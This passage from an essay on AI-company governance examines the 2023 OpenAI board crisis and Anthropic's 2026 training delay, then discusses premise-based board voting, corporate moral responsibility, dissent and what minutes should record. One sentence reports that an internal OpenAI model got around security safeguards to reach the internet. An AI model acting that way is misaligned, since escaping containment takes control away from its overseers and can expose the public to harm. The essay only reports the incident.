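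The board justified its decision by Altman's lack of candour rather than by a moral theory, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner testified that there was no single cause but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had already said in 2023 that the decision was about trust and not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Altman told the jury that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*), but those claims were mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the ruling does not show whether the four directors were right about Altman.

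A board settling a moral question still needs candour from executives. McCauley said that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, said the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without communicating with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Directors can't judge P if they don't trust the chief executive's account of a model, whatever they think about Q.

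The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they needed other people's support to make the dismissal last. Murati had complained about his management, and Toner testified that these complaints had added materially to the board's own concerns. But Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared the company would fall apart. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Murati's signature came first. Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would help decide it.

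Murati's position may have been consistent, since someone can think both that her boss is deceptive and that firing him will destroy the company. But the directors seem to have made her central to their plan without making sure she would defend it.

Sutskever's case is even more useful for a board that records its reasons, because he changed his conclusion but kept his premise about Altman's conduct. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled a 52-page document on what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Within days of Altman's removal, Sutskever voted to reinstate him. CTech quotes his explanation that otherwise "the company would be destroyed". He still confirmed his evidence in court in 2026.

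The board did not treat the company's survival as a separate question from the start, so the directors had to decide in the middle of a crisis how much damage they would accept to remove a chief executive they did not trust. According to Toner, an OpenAI lawyer told her that the dismissal might bring the company down, and that she would breach her duties as a director if she did not resign at once.

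Explaining the decision better might also have helped. The employees' letter complained about the board's process. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, testified that he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. We can't tell whether a fuller explanation would have persuaded staff who thought the company was about to collapse.

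The board in the worked example would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's, because four of its five directors oppose the delay they would have to defend, while the four directors who dismissed Altman agreed with one another. Before voting on P and Q, the directors in the example should promise one another to support whatever decision follows. They should also ask the chief executive whether she would carry out a delay, and find out who else could release the model without the board's approval. She may treat the question as an offer of a veto, so the chair should make clear that the board wants to know what she will do, not whether she agrees. The directors should also have a replacement in mind in case she refuses.

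### Anthropic's changed commitments

Anthropic has publicly revised its position twice within a year. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause regardless of what its rivals did. In November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

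Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

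Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. He described it as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI, by contrast, delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

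A company can consistently drop a promise to pause and later delay voluntarily, because it can do something that it has not promised to do. Director A, the absolutist, would probably care more about February, when the company gave up a rule that was supposed to hold even when it put the company at a disadvantage, while Director B, who balances considerations, might care more about November, when the company acted on its assessment of the risks it faced.

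*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes AI can be built safely. It adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a commitment of a sort, but it is unclear whose belief it depends on. Amodei, the board and the trust that elects many of the board's members could each reach a different view about whether AI can be built safely.

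Critics doubt that the delay goes far enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company. But he thinks that its safety standards are still badly inadequate and that, by racing to build more powerful AI, it makes its rivals race too. Nolan reports that safety researchers who have broken with the company similarly say it has pushed the industry closer to using AI models to build ever more capable successors. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model for such work, but Anthropic is trying a wait of only 14 days.

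People also disagree about how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would do little harm or would improve the company's reputation, though share prices move for many reasons.

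The public knows much less about who made the decision. Amodei announced it on his own website, and Nolan and Lotz attribute it to him or to the company without reporting a vote by the board or a request from the trust. That makes it hard to tell whose moral views the delay reflects, who could reverse it in January, and whether they would need anyone else's agreement.

### Who answers for a decision most directors opposed?

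If people die in the worked example because the delay kept a helpful model from doctors, B and D can say that they rejected Q, and C and E can say that they rejected P. Only A accepted both reasons and the conclusion, but she cast just one of the five votes on each.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when nobody wanted the result. Suppose a board agrees to release a model if its tests were thorough, its safeguards are strong, and staff can shut it down in an emergency. Of the five directors, A and B doubt the tests, C and D doubt the safeguards, and E doubts the shutdown plan. Each condition passes, by votes of 3 to 2, 3 to 2 and 4 to 1, so the company releases a model that all five directors think it should hold back. If the safeguards then fail and people die, C and D can say that they warned about the safeguards, while the other three can say that they made an honest mistake about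 them and opposed the release for other reasons.

Pettit describes such cases as leaving a "deficit in the accounting books". Something wrong has happened, but the blame that individuals deserve does not add up to the wrong. He fills the deficit by holding the company responsible as well. As de Haan explains, List and Pettit think a group is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

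- It faces a choice between options that can be right or wrong.
- It has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge them.
- It has enough control to choose between them.

The company in the example meets all three. Between them, its directors had noticed every weakness, and they could have chosen a different procedure. Blaming the company does not excuse the directors, because on Pettit's view the company's responsibility is added to theirs.

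One objection is that the deficit is smaller than it looks. The five directors chose the voting procedure, saw what it had produced, and could have stopped the release with a unanimous vote. They are to blame for doing nothing, even if none of them is to blame for any one finding. The objection seems right for a small board whose members know how everyone voted. Pettit's argument is stronger for large companies in which an engineer knows about one fault, a manager in another country knows about a second, and nobody can put the two together.

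Another objection is that a company cannot feel guilt or go to prison. A fine falls on stockholders, including some who bought their shares after the harm, and perhaps on staff who had no part in it. This is a good reason to choose penalties carefully; a court might, for example, order the company to change its procedures or pay the victims. But the objection does not show that the company was blameless, and the victims may have nobody else who can afford to compensate them.

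De Haan considers a third objection, that a company could escape blame by reorganising in a way that destroys its moral competence. He distinguishes excuses, which cover a single act, from exemptions, which apply to agents who cannot respond to moral reasons at all, such as small children. A company that had disabled itself might seem exempt. De Haan replies that we can trace the later harm back to the decision to reorganise, much as we blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink. Unlike a person with permanent brain damage, a company can also always regain its moral abilities, because somebody can change its rules again, and it can then answer for what it did in the meantime. It is less clear what this achieves if the company goes bankrupt first.

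### The director who dissents

A recorded dissent can protect a director as well as inform her successors. Under section 174 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, for instance, directors who approve an unlawful dividend can be personally liable for it, but one who dissented may avoid liability by having her dissent entered in the minutes at the time. Dissent can also reduce moral blame. It is hard to blame C for the failed safeguards if C voted against them, explained why and asked for another test, but easier if C had doubts and kept quiet.

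The premise-based procedure complicates dissent, because a director can help produce a result that she opposes. B votes for P and against Q, and would vote against the delay. If the minutes recorded only that B had dissented, readers might think B considered the model safe. The secretary should record B's vote on each claim separately from B's objection to the conclusion.

A director who dissents still has duties. B should either help carry out the delay or resign, and should not encourage staff to ignore it. But B may keep arguing, and may ask to reopen Q when the rules allow. Courts publish dissenting opinions partly because a later majority may agree with them, and B's reasons could help a future board in the same way.

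### What to put in the record

For the release decision, a good record would contain:

- the exact wording of P, Q and R, including what counts as a catastrophe and over what period
- the voting procedure, and the date on which the board chose it, so that readers can see that nobody picked it for its result
- each director's vote and credence on each claim, with reasons
- the evidence for P, and any test result that would change the finding
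- which findings lapse with this model and which apply to later ones
- any earlier decision that conflicts with this one, and whether the board has kept or revised it
- dissents, personal stakes and abstentions
- who will carry out the delay, who can end it early, and what the company will tell its staff
- the date of the next review, and the notice and votes needed to reopen each claim.

Lawyers may reasonably advise the board to write much less, because opponents in a lawsuit can often obtain minutes. Directors may also stop expressing doubts if they expect strangers to read them. The board could compromise by keeping the formal minutes short and putting the directors' notes in a confidential annex, though a court might order the company to produce that too. Writing nothing down is not much safer. Much of what the public now knows about OpenAI's 2023 dismissal of Altman comes from depositions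 given years later, and from 78 text messages that he and Murati exchanged over 14 hours while the board was looking for a new chief executive.
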